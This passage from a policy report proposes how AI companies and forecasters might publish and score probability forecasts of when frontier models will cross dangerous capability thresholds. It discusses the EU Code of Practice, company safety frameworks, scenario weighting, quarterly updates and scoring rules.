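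The form also lets the company choose the number of months, which can make the same forecast look alarming or reassuring. On the slower trend, the chance of a crossing is 44% within 12 months but only 2% within six. The percentiles also leave no obvious place to enter the chance that the company never reaches the tier. The unsure forecaster from the start of the report gave a 15% chance of no crossing, so they have no 90th percentile to enter.

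### Pooling companies' forecasts

The signatories have discussed making forecasts together. They meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute presented ways to forecast when models will reach higher tiers. One idea was to ask every company the same questions twice a year and pool the answers anonymously. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that more work was needed on the methods and on how companies would apply them.

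The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the next meeting, on 17 July, and does not mention pooled forecasts. The safety discussion covered how to monitor models after release and when a company may go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has done so.

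A pooled forecast would need a common question, because companies define their tiers differently. Suppose four companies put their own chances of crossing a common threshold within a year at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The average, 30%, describes a typical company, but a government preparing for the first dangerous model needs the chance that *at least one* company crosses. If each figure is right, that chance is at least 60%, and it is about 80% if the four crossings are independent. The organisers could get it more directly by also asking each company for the chance that any company will cross.

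Anonymity is hard to protect with so few participants. The company that answered 10% can work out from the average that the other three answers add up to 110%. Anonymity would also prevent outsiders from scoring individual companies. An independent organiser could keep the named answers, score them privately, and publish only the pooled result.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the company must write under the EU Code. It defines three tiers each for cyber risk, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, and loss of control, but does not estimate when OpenAI's models will exceed them. The estimates may be in the unredacted version, so their absence from the summary doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its commitment. The company has not yet defined tiers for harmful manipulation,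 so the timeline requirement does not apply to that risk.

OpenAI may also have no higher published tier of cyber risk left to forecast. In September, it said that Astra had met the Critical level in its older *Preparedness Framework*. Tier 3, the highest tier it has published, has almost the same definition, so Astra may already be in it. METR's example framework avoids this problem by always including at least one tier beyond the company's current models.

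Anthropic's main policy also doesn't cover when its models will cross each threshold. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months with a section called "Looking forward", but that section is for its plans to monitor and reduce risks. The policy is separate from the documents Anthropic writes to comply with the law.

Anthropic once had a rule that implied a rough forecast. Under its first policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to give warning before a model's effective scale had grown another sixfold. If scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, that gives about ten months' notice, or five if progress is twice as fast. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By February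 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult even to rule out that a current model had already crossed its AI research threshold.

Anthropic does publish target dates for some of its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, to find ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It finished on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic doesn't publish when it expects to need its safeguards. This is partly understandable, since a company has more control over its own projects than over what a new model turns out to be able to do.

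Google DeepMind uses what it calls early-warning evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), these are meant to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next evaluation. This is close to an exceedance forecast over a short period, but a flag gives less information than a probability because "may reach" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

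Forecasts of when AI will cross thresholds have never been a standard part of companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features the policies share, and the only one about timing concerns when to run tests. The policies have many other gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

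California's law, SB 53, seems to require less than the EU Code. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in introducing its own. A company can do that without forecasting anything. OpenAI also uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law, so it evidently does not think the law requires timelines.

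### Incentives and inside information

A company that expects to cross a tier soon has reasons to understate the probability. A high estimate could lead the AI Office to ask why the company's safeguards aren't ready, and could alarm the public if it leaked. But when the company is raising money, it may want investors to believe that its next model will be far more capable than the last.

Scoring the forecasts would reduce both temptations. Suppose a company believes the chance of a crossing is q but reports p. Its expected loss from inaccuracy is w(p − q)², where w is how much it cares about its score, and each unit of reported probability costs it k in unwanted attention. The company does best by reporting

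p = q − k/(2w)

If q is 40%, k is 0.3 and w is 1, the company reports 25%. If a high probability instead helps it attract investors, k is −0.3 and it reports 55%. Doubling w halves the distortion in both cases. As long as nobody scores companies' estimates, w is probably small.

Pooling would not remove the distortion. If the company that believed 60% in the earlier example reported 10%, the average would fall from 30% to 17.5%. Because the false answer would be combined with the others, nobody outside could tell that the average was too low.

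The AI Office can compare a company's confidential estimate with what the company tells investors. If a company wrote in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold, as Zinner reports Anthropic did in November, but estimated in its EU framework that it had only a small chance of exceeding a similar tier within a year, the Office could ask it to explain the difference. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they have a reason to be accurate in a prospectus, though vague words such as "may" leave them plenty of room to exaggerate.

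On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause should have little effect on a company's estimate, in an EU framework, of when it will have a model above the next tier, because it can have such a model without releasing it. A pause in training would affect the estimate much more. The estimate therefore depends partly on the company's own plans, and the company should state whether it assumes that training will continue.

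The reason to ask companies for forecasts is that they have information outsiders lack, such as test results for unreleased models and plans for future training runs. METR, for example, needed internal data to measure Anthropic's acceleration. This advantage is probably largest for forecasts of the next few months, because the models in question already exist or are in training. For a crossing several years away, a company faces most of the same unknowns as everyone else.

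An outside forecaster should take a company's estimate for the next six months seriously, and give it more weight when it goes against the company's interests. If a company wants to avoid new duties, an estimate of a 60% chance of crossing a threshold is more believable than an estimate of 5%. Inside knowledge does not guarantee a good forecast even at short range, though. Anthropic noticed one acceleration only after it had happened.

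## What should an AI threshold forecast report, and how often should it be updated?

A forecast of when AI will cross dangerous capability thresholds should give a range for the chance of a crossing within each of several fixed periods, for each scenario. It should rate the evidence behind those ranges and state in advance what will count as a crossing. Forecasters should update it every three months, and sooner after a major new model or a change to the tests. No organisation appears to publish threshold forecasts in this form, so the sample report below is a proposal. Two recent surveys contain most of its parts.

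### Two surveys that come close

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Experts answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives their median answers.

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
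|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are exceedance probabilities by date and scenario, the basic layout of a threshold report. But the event being forecast is a disaster, whereas a threshold forecast has to warn people while they can still prepare. The gap between the rows also doesn't isolate the effect of speeding AI up, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too, such as how strictly governments regulate AI. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk.

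In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast US economic growth overall, and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Participants also estimated the probability of each scenario, which is needed to combine the scenarios. On average, the economists put 38.6% on slow progress, 47.4% on moderate and 14.0% on rapid.

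The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the overall forecast was consistent with the conditional ones. They then let anyone whose answers failed the check revise them. This check would be stricter for a threshold report, because the overall chance of a crossing must equal the weighted average of the chances under each scenario. The medians that Karger and colleagues collected don't have to satisfy this equation.

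Their scenarios did not cover the slowest possible progress. Even in the slow-progress scenario, by 2030 AI does half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less than this could only choose the closest match, so the slowest scenario in a threshold report should have no lower limit.

### A sample report

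Each row of the proposed report is a threshold with its own resolution rule. These four rows use definitions that already exist.

| Threshold | Definition | What settles the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost (Anthropic's July 2026 policy) | Three outside evaluators, named in advance, vote six months after the deadline |
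| Pace of AI progress | Five times the baseline rate for three months (the rule from Anterola and colleagues) | Test scores and release dates |
| Biological weapons | Anthropic's upper threshold (July 2026 policy) | Anthropic's own finding, or the evaluators' vote if it publishes none |
| Cyberattacks | Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold | Google DeepMind's own finding, or the evaluators' vote if it publishes none |

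The columns are lead times of 6, 12, 24 and 60 months. Trends are most reliable over the first six months and give little support for forecasts beyond 24. The 60-month column is for preparations that take years, such as training specialists. Keeping the columns fixed stops a forecaster from picking whichever period makes the risk look largest or smallest.

The AI research row below uses illustrative numbers. It gives the chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will have such a model, released or internal, by the end of each period.

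| Scenario | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0–5% | 0–13% | 2–65% | 2–100% |
| Continued | 0–6% | 1–45% | 29–97% | 29–100% |
| AI-accelerated | 5–45% | 38–89% | 66–100% | 66–100% |
| Combined (weights of 25%, 50% and 25%) | 1–16% | 10–48% | 32–89% | 32–100% |
| Confidence | medium | low | very low | very low |

The numbers start from the earlier crossing calculation, in which the best model has a task time horizon of 16 hours. Nobody knows what horizon a model would need to replace a research staff. The low end of each range assumes 1,600 hours and the high end assumes 160. The ranges then widen to allow for the possibility that the whole method is wrong:

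low end = (1 − w) × L

high end = (1 − w) × H + w

L and H are the two calculated probabilities, and w is the chance that the method is wrong, in which case the true probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the example, w is 5% for six months, 10% for 12 and 25% for 24. In the continued scenario, the calculated probabilities for 12 months are 1% and 39%, so the published range is 1% (0.9 × 1%) to 45% (0.9 × 39% + 10%).

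The 60-month column uses no trend. A crossing within two years is also a crossing within five, so the low end of the 60-month range can't be below the 24-month figure. The high end is 100% because nothing rules a crossing out. An expert panel could give a narrower range, which the report should label as the panel's judgement.

The values of w are guesses, but forecasters already make similar corrections. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the group's model and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter in an earlier version of the group's model could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecast that used only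 one value of that parameter would leave out most of the uncertainty.

### How to read the row

The earlier safeguard is worth building if the chance of a crossing is above 15%. In the 12-month column, the whole range for the slower scenario is below 15%, so the company can wait. The whole range for the AI-accelerated scenario is above 15%, so the company should build the safeguard. The continued scenario ranges from 1% to 45%, which is too wide to decide either way, mostly because it is unclear what horizon is dangerous.

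The middle of a range is not a best estimate, since the two ends come from different assumptions about the threshold.

In this proposal, a medium confidence rating requires that testers can measure the ability, that the tests have room for higher scores, and that different interpretations of the threshold give similar answers in the continued scenario. Those answers are similar at six months but differ widely at 12 months, so the rating falls to low. From 24 months on, the trend itself may not last. A high rating would also require a record of accurate threshold forecasts, which nobody has.

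Agreement between methods can raise confidence if the methods are independent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on task time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third method, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the *extra* speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

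### One company or any company

A forecast that OpenAI will cross a threshold is different from a forecast that any company will, and the relationship between the two depends on how correlated the companies' progress is. For example, if three companies each have a 20% chance of crossing within a year, the chance that at least one crosses is about 49% when their outcomes are independent, but only 20% when either all of them cross or none do.

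| How the crossings are related | At least one crosses | All three cross |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Partly linked | 39% | 4% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, there is a one-in-three chance of a research advance that all three companies can use. Each company has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold with the advance and a 5% chance without it, which still averages 20%. This is probably the most realistic of the three cases, since AI companies share suppliers and ideas.

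A government that worries most about the company with the weakest safeguards needs the probability that this company will cross the threshold, as well as the probability that at least one company will. Stronger links between companies make it less likely that at least one crosses but more likely that several cross in the same year, which would be harder for a regulator to handle.

The sample row covers any of the three companies because METR's trend follows the best model from any developer. A row for one company has to start from that company's own best model. In the continued scenario, with the danger threshold at 160 hours and no allowance for a faulty method, a company whose best model is one doubling behind has a 15% chance of crossing within a year, compared with 39% for the leader. The report should include both kinds of row and check them against each other, since the chance for "any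 company" can't be lower than the highest single-company chance or higher than the sum of the single-company chances.

### When to combine the scenarios

Climate scientists usually publish their scenarios without probabilities, and some have argued this is the right choice. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, describe the usual approach as "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and policymakers then choose the policy with the best expected result. This works for well-defined problems but can fail under what they call deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results.

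They warn that decision makers tend to treat any published probability as a fact about the world, and to believe whichever experts' numbers suit their values. AI thresholds fit this description of deep uncertainty well, because forecasters disagree about which model to use and the sample's scenario weights of 25%, 50% and 25% are invented.

Lempert and colleagues propose starting from a policy and asking what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. In the sample row, suppose a manager is sure that the next year will be either slower or AI-accelerated. The safeguard is then worth building if the chance of acceleration is at least 3% using the high ends of the 12-month ranges, or at least 40% using the low ends. The manager only needs to judge whether the chance of acceleration is below 3%, above 40%, or somewhere in between. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this approach still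 relies on judgement, because someone has to choose the models and the policies to compare.

The case for combining scenarios is that readers will combine them anyway. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) notes that studies of scenarios without likelihoods mainly either pick out a few of interest or treat them all equally. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) adds that calling every scenario equally plausible amounts to saying that none is more likely than another. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) points out that scenarios without probabilities are also hard to use in a risk assessment. Someone with one budget for safeguards has to choose a single amount to spend across all the scenarios.

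The choice of weights does matter. These are the combined 12-month ranges for the sample row under three sets of weights.

| Weights for slower, continued and AI-accelerated | Chance of a crossing within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% (the economists' weights) | 6–39% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% (the sample's weights) | 10–48% |
| One third each | 13–49% |

The economists judged different scenarios, so their weights are only for comparison. The AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also disagreed with one another, with the middle half of their answers for slow progress running from 16.5% to 60%.

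Whether to combine scenarios depends on what the reader controls, as it did for the government comparing climate policies and the city planning a sea wall. *The Scenario Culture* observes that a decision maker's own actions can change how likely each scenario is. An AI company falls between the two cases, because it controls how much of its own research it hands over to AI but not what its rivals do. Its forecast should give a separate probability for each choice it could make, averaged over what its rivals might do.

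The report should always show the separate scenarios, followed by one combined row with its weights, so that readers who disagree with them can substitute their own. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* similarly combines scenarios with probabilities. It sets the most uncertain factors to particular values and gives probabilities within each case.

### An update every three months

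Climate forecasters can publish once a year, as WMO does, because the climate changes slowly, but AI changes too fast for annual forecasts. If task time horizons double every four months, three months is almost a quarter of the time needed to go from 16 to 160 hours.

A quarterly schedule is hard to keep. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but other publications and changes to the model delayed its second-quarter update until 16 August, when it came out as "Q2.5". Large surveys are slower still. Karger and colleagues collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents needed eight hours on average. Detailed scenarios also take time. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that compares its method for writing AI scenarios to the one behind the IPCC's, started with 25 factors that might shape AI's development. The work lasted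 from August 2024 to April 2025, and the team had to keep revising the scenarios as AI advanced.

A small permanent team could update the 6-, 12- and 24-month columns on fixed dates each quarter, and an expert panel could review the scenario weights and the 60-month column once a year. The team would publish even if no number had changed, because otherwise readers couldn't tell a stable forecast from a neglected one.

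Some events can't wait for the next date. The team would also publish an update within two weeks if:

- a new model's result falls outside the 80% range that the last forecast gave for it
- testers revise a test that the forecast depends on
- a company rewrites a threshold, or declares that it has crossed one
- a leading company pauses or restarts training.

Writing this list in advance matters. A team that chose for itself when to publish might respond to alarming news and overlook reassuring news.

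### Accounting for each change

When a probability changes, forecasters should show how much of the change came from the passage of time, new evidence, a new method and a redefined threshold. Budget forecasters already do something similar. *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024), from the US Congressional Budget Office, has a chapter on how the office's projections had changed since February, with separate parts for new laws, economic changes and technical changes.

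The AI version might look like this if we use the continued scenario, set the danger threshold at 160 hours and, for simplicity, ignore the chance that the method is faulty.

| Step | Best model's horizon | Dangerous horizon | Chance within 12 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast | 16 hours | 160 hours | 39% | |
| Passing time: three months of expected progress | 27 hours | 160 hours | 67% | +28 points |
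| New evidence: the best model reaches only 20 hours | 20 hours | 160 hours | 50% | −17 points |
| New method: a revised test puts the same model at 25 hours | 25 hours | 160 hours | 63% | +13 points |
| Redefined threshold: the company raises its standard | 25 hours | 320 hours | 28% | −35 points |

The published figure fell from 39% in January to 28% in April because the company had changed its definition of the threshold. Under the old definition, the chance would have risen to 63%. Someone who saw only the two published figures would conclude that the danger had receded.

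The passage of time has such a large effect because each update moves the 12-month window forward. The January forecast stays open until its original deadline. If progress had gone as expected, its probability in April would have been 35%, close to the original 39%.

The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. If the team accounted for the redefined threshold before the new method, the redefinition would lower the probability by 29 points instead of 35, and the new method would raise it by 7 instead of 13. Neither order is more correct, so the team should choose one and keep to it.

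When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates in spring 2026, it gave a similar list of reasons, though without a figure for each. It had switched to METR's new test version, added newly tested models and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He did not change his definition of an automated coder, so this was a new judgement about where the threshold lies and belongs under new evidence rather than under a redefined threshold.

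Expert panels need one more category, for changes in who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. Since the same people answered both times, new panel members can't explain the rise.

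Old forecasts should stay public, along with the reasons for them. The AI Futures Project could reconstruct only part of its own forecasting history. For example, Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he later wrote "I forget why I updated". Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, is a better example. It publishes AI systems' political forecasts with their dates and reasons, and keeps questions on display after they have resolved or the organisers have cancelled them. Keeping cancelled questions on display makes it harder for a forecaster to quietly delete embarrassing ones.

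### What can be scored

Forecasters can score the 6- and 12-month columns within a reasonable time if they commit in advance to a single probability for each range, which the Brier score requires. For the combined 12-month range of 10–48%, this might be 25%, which would score 0.06 if no crossing happened and 0.56 if one did. This figure is only for judging the forecaster, and readers should plan with the range.

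Each scenario also needs a resolution rule, because a forecast for a given scenario can be scored only if that scenario happens. The rule should depend on inputs to AI research, because a rule based on how capable AI becomes would be partly circular. For example, the AI-accelerated scenario could apply if an outside evaluator finds that AI has at least doubled the speed of research at a leading company. The slower scenario could apply if no company meets that condition and spending on computing power grows at less than half its 2025 rate. Anything else would count as the continued scenario.

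Clear wording prevents later arguments about whether a forecast came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten of its predictions from the previous year and found two hits, three misses and five "partials". Publishing the grades is commendable, but a verdict of "partial" is hard to turn into a score.

Even a clear rule can exclude an event that seems to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released. The institute was right to apply its rule as written and to report the suspension anyway, which helps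 readers judge whether the question was too narrow.

The larger problem is that there are too few forecasts to score. In the earlier calibration example, detecting a forecaster's error took about 44 independent events, and related thresholds each provide less evidence than an independent event. If n outcomes have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so eight thresholds with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. Even if successive periods were independent, accumulating the equivalent of 44 independent events would take decades for most lead times.

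| Lead time | Years to collect 44 independent outcomes from eight thresholds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 25 |
| 24 months | 50 |
| 60 months | 124 |

Forecasters can shorten this by adding practice questions about lower thresholds and ordinary test results in many fields. Forty questions with an average correlation of 0.1 are worth about eight independent ones, so six-month forecasts would reach the equivalent of 44 independent questions in under three years. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that this will be soon enough, because track records for predicting future models' abilities don't yet exist and there may not be many generations of models left before AI becomes dangerous.

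Practice questions also can't test every part of a threshold forecast. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's AI test scores but expect human-level AI at very different times, because they disagree about how much the tests mean. Its example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is decades away. Both could forecast test scores equally well, so their accuracy on those questions would not show which of them was right about the threshold.

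No one can score the 60-month column in time to be useful, but its revisions offer a weaker check. If forecasters can predict that they will soon raise a probability, they should raise it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would have been 1 in 32. His next revisions moved the median later.

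### Objections to publishing

Some readers will object that figures such as 13% and 45% look more precise than the evidence allows. Including ranges and a confidence rating partly addresses this. Rounding every figure to the nearest 5% would also help, but the 13% in the slower scenario would become 15%, the level at which the company is undecided about the safeguard. The report could print rounded figures and put the exact ones in a data file. These measures wouldn't fully answer Lempert and colleagues, since people can treat a range as fact as easily as a single number. But leaving out the probabilities wouldn't make people more cautious if they relied on a predicted date instead.

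Companies and forecasters could also game the report. A company might delay a finding until after a deadline or rewrite a threshold it was about to cross. The outside vote and the fixed version of each definition guard against both. A forecaster could give very wide ranges to avoid being wrong, so the report needs scoring figures. It is harder to stop a company from using a low probability to justify delaying safeguards. If a regulator required a safeguard whenever the high end of the range was above 15%, every company would have a reason to argue for 14%. Independent forecasters should therefore set the numbers after hearing the companies' evidence, and a company should never use a low forecast as a reason not to test the models it already has.

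Public alarm is a reasonable worry, because a newspaper could quote the 89% in the AI-accelerated row without its scenario. But forecasts given as dates have not prevented alarm. The AI Futures Project says that it can't confidently predict a specific year for AGI, yet the *Daily Mirror* covered its work under the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". A threshold report can make accurate coverage easier by opening with a sentence that journalists can copy, such as:

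> The chance that a leading company will have AI able to replace its researchers within a year is between 10% and 48%. The range is wide because nobody knows how capable such an AI would have to be.

Nobody has tested whether such a sentence would reduce alarm, and some alarm may be justified. If the probability is high, the public has a good reason to know.

The most serious objection is that a detailed forecast could reveal sensitive information. A row on biological weapons that named the step AI was about to master would direct attackers to that step. A row for a single company could reveal its training plans to rivals. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and have outside experts review them, except where publication would be unsafe, for example by alerting malicious actors to new ways of causing harm.

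The same principle could apply to forecasts. The public version would give the ranges, the confidence rating and a broad description of each threshold. For the most sensitive risks, it would give forecasts only for "any company", not for named ones. Regulators would receive the full version, much as the EU's AI Office already receives companies' unredacted frameworks. The forecasters would also leave a sealed, dated copy with an outside body, which would release it once the information was no longer dangerous. Knowing that people could score the secret forecasts years later would give forecasters a reason to be honest in them.
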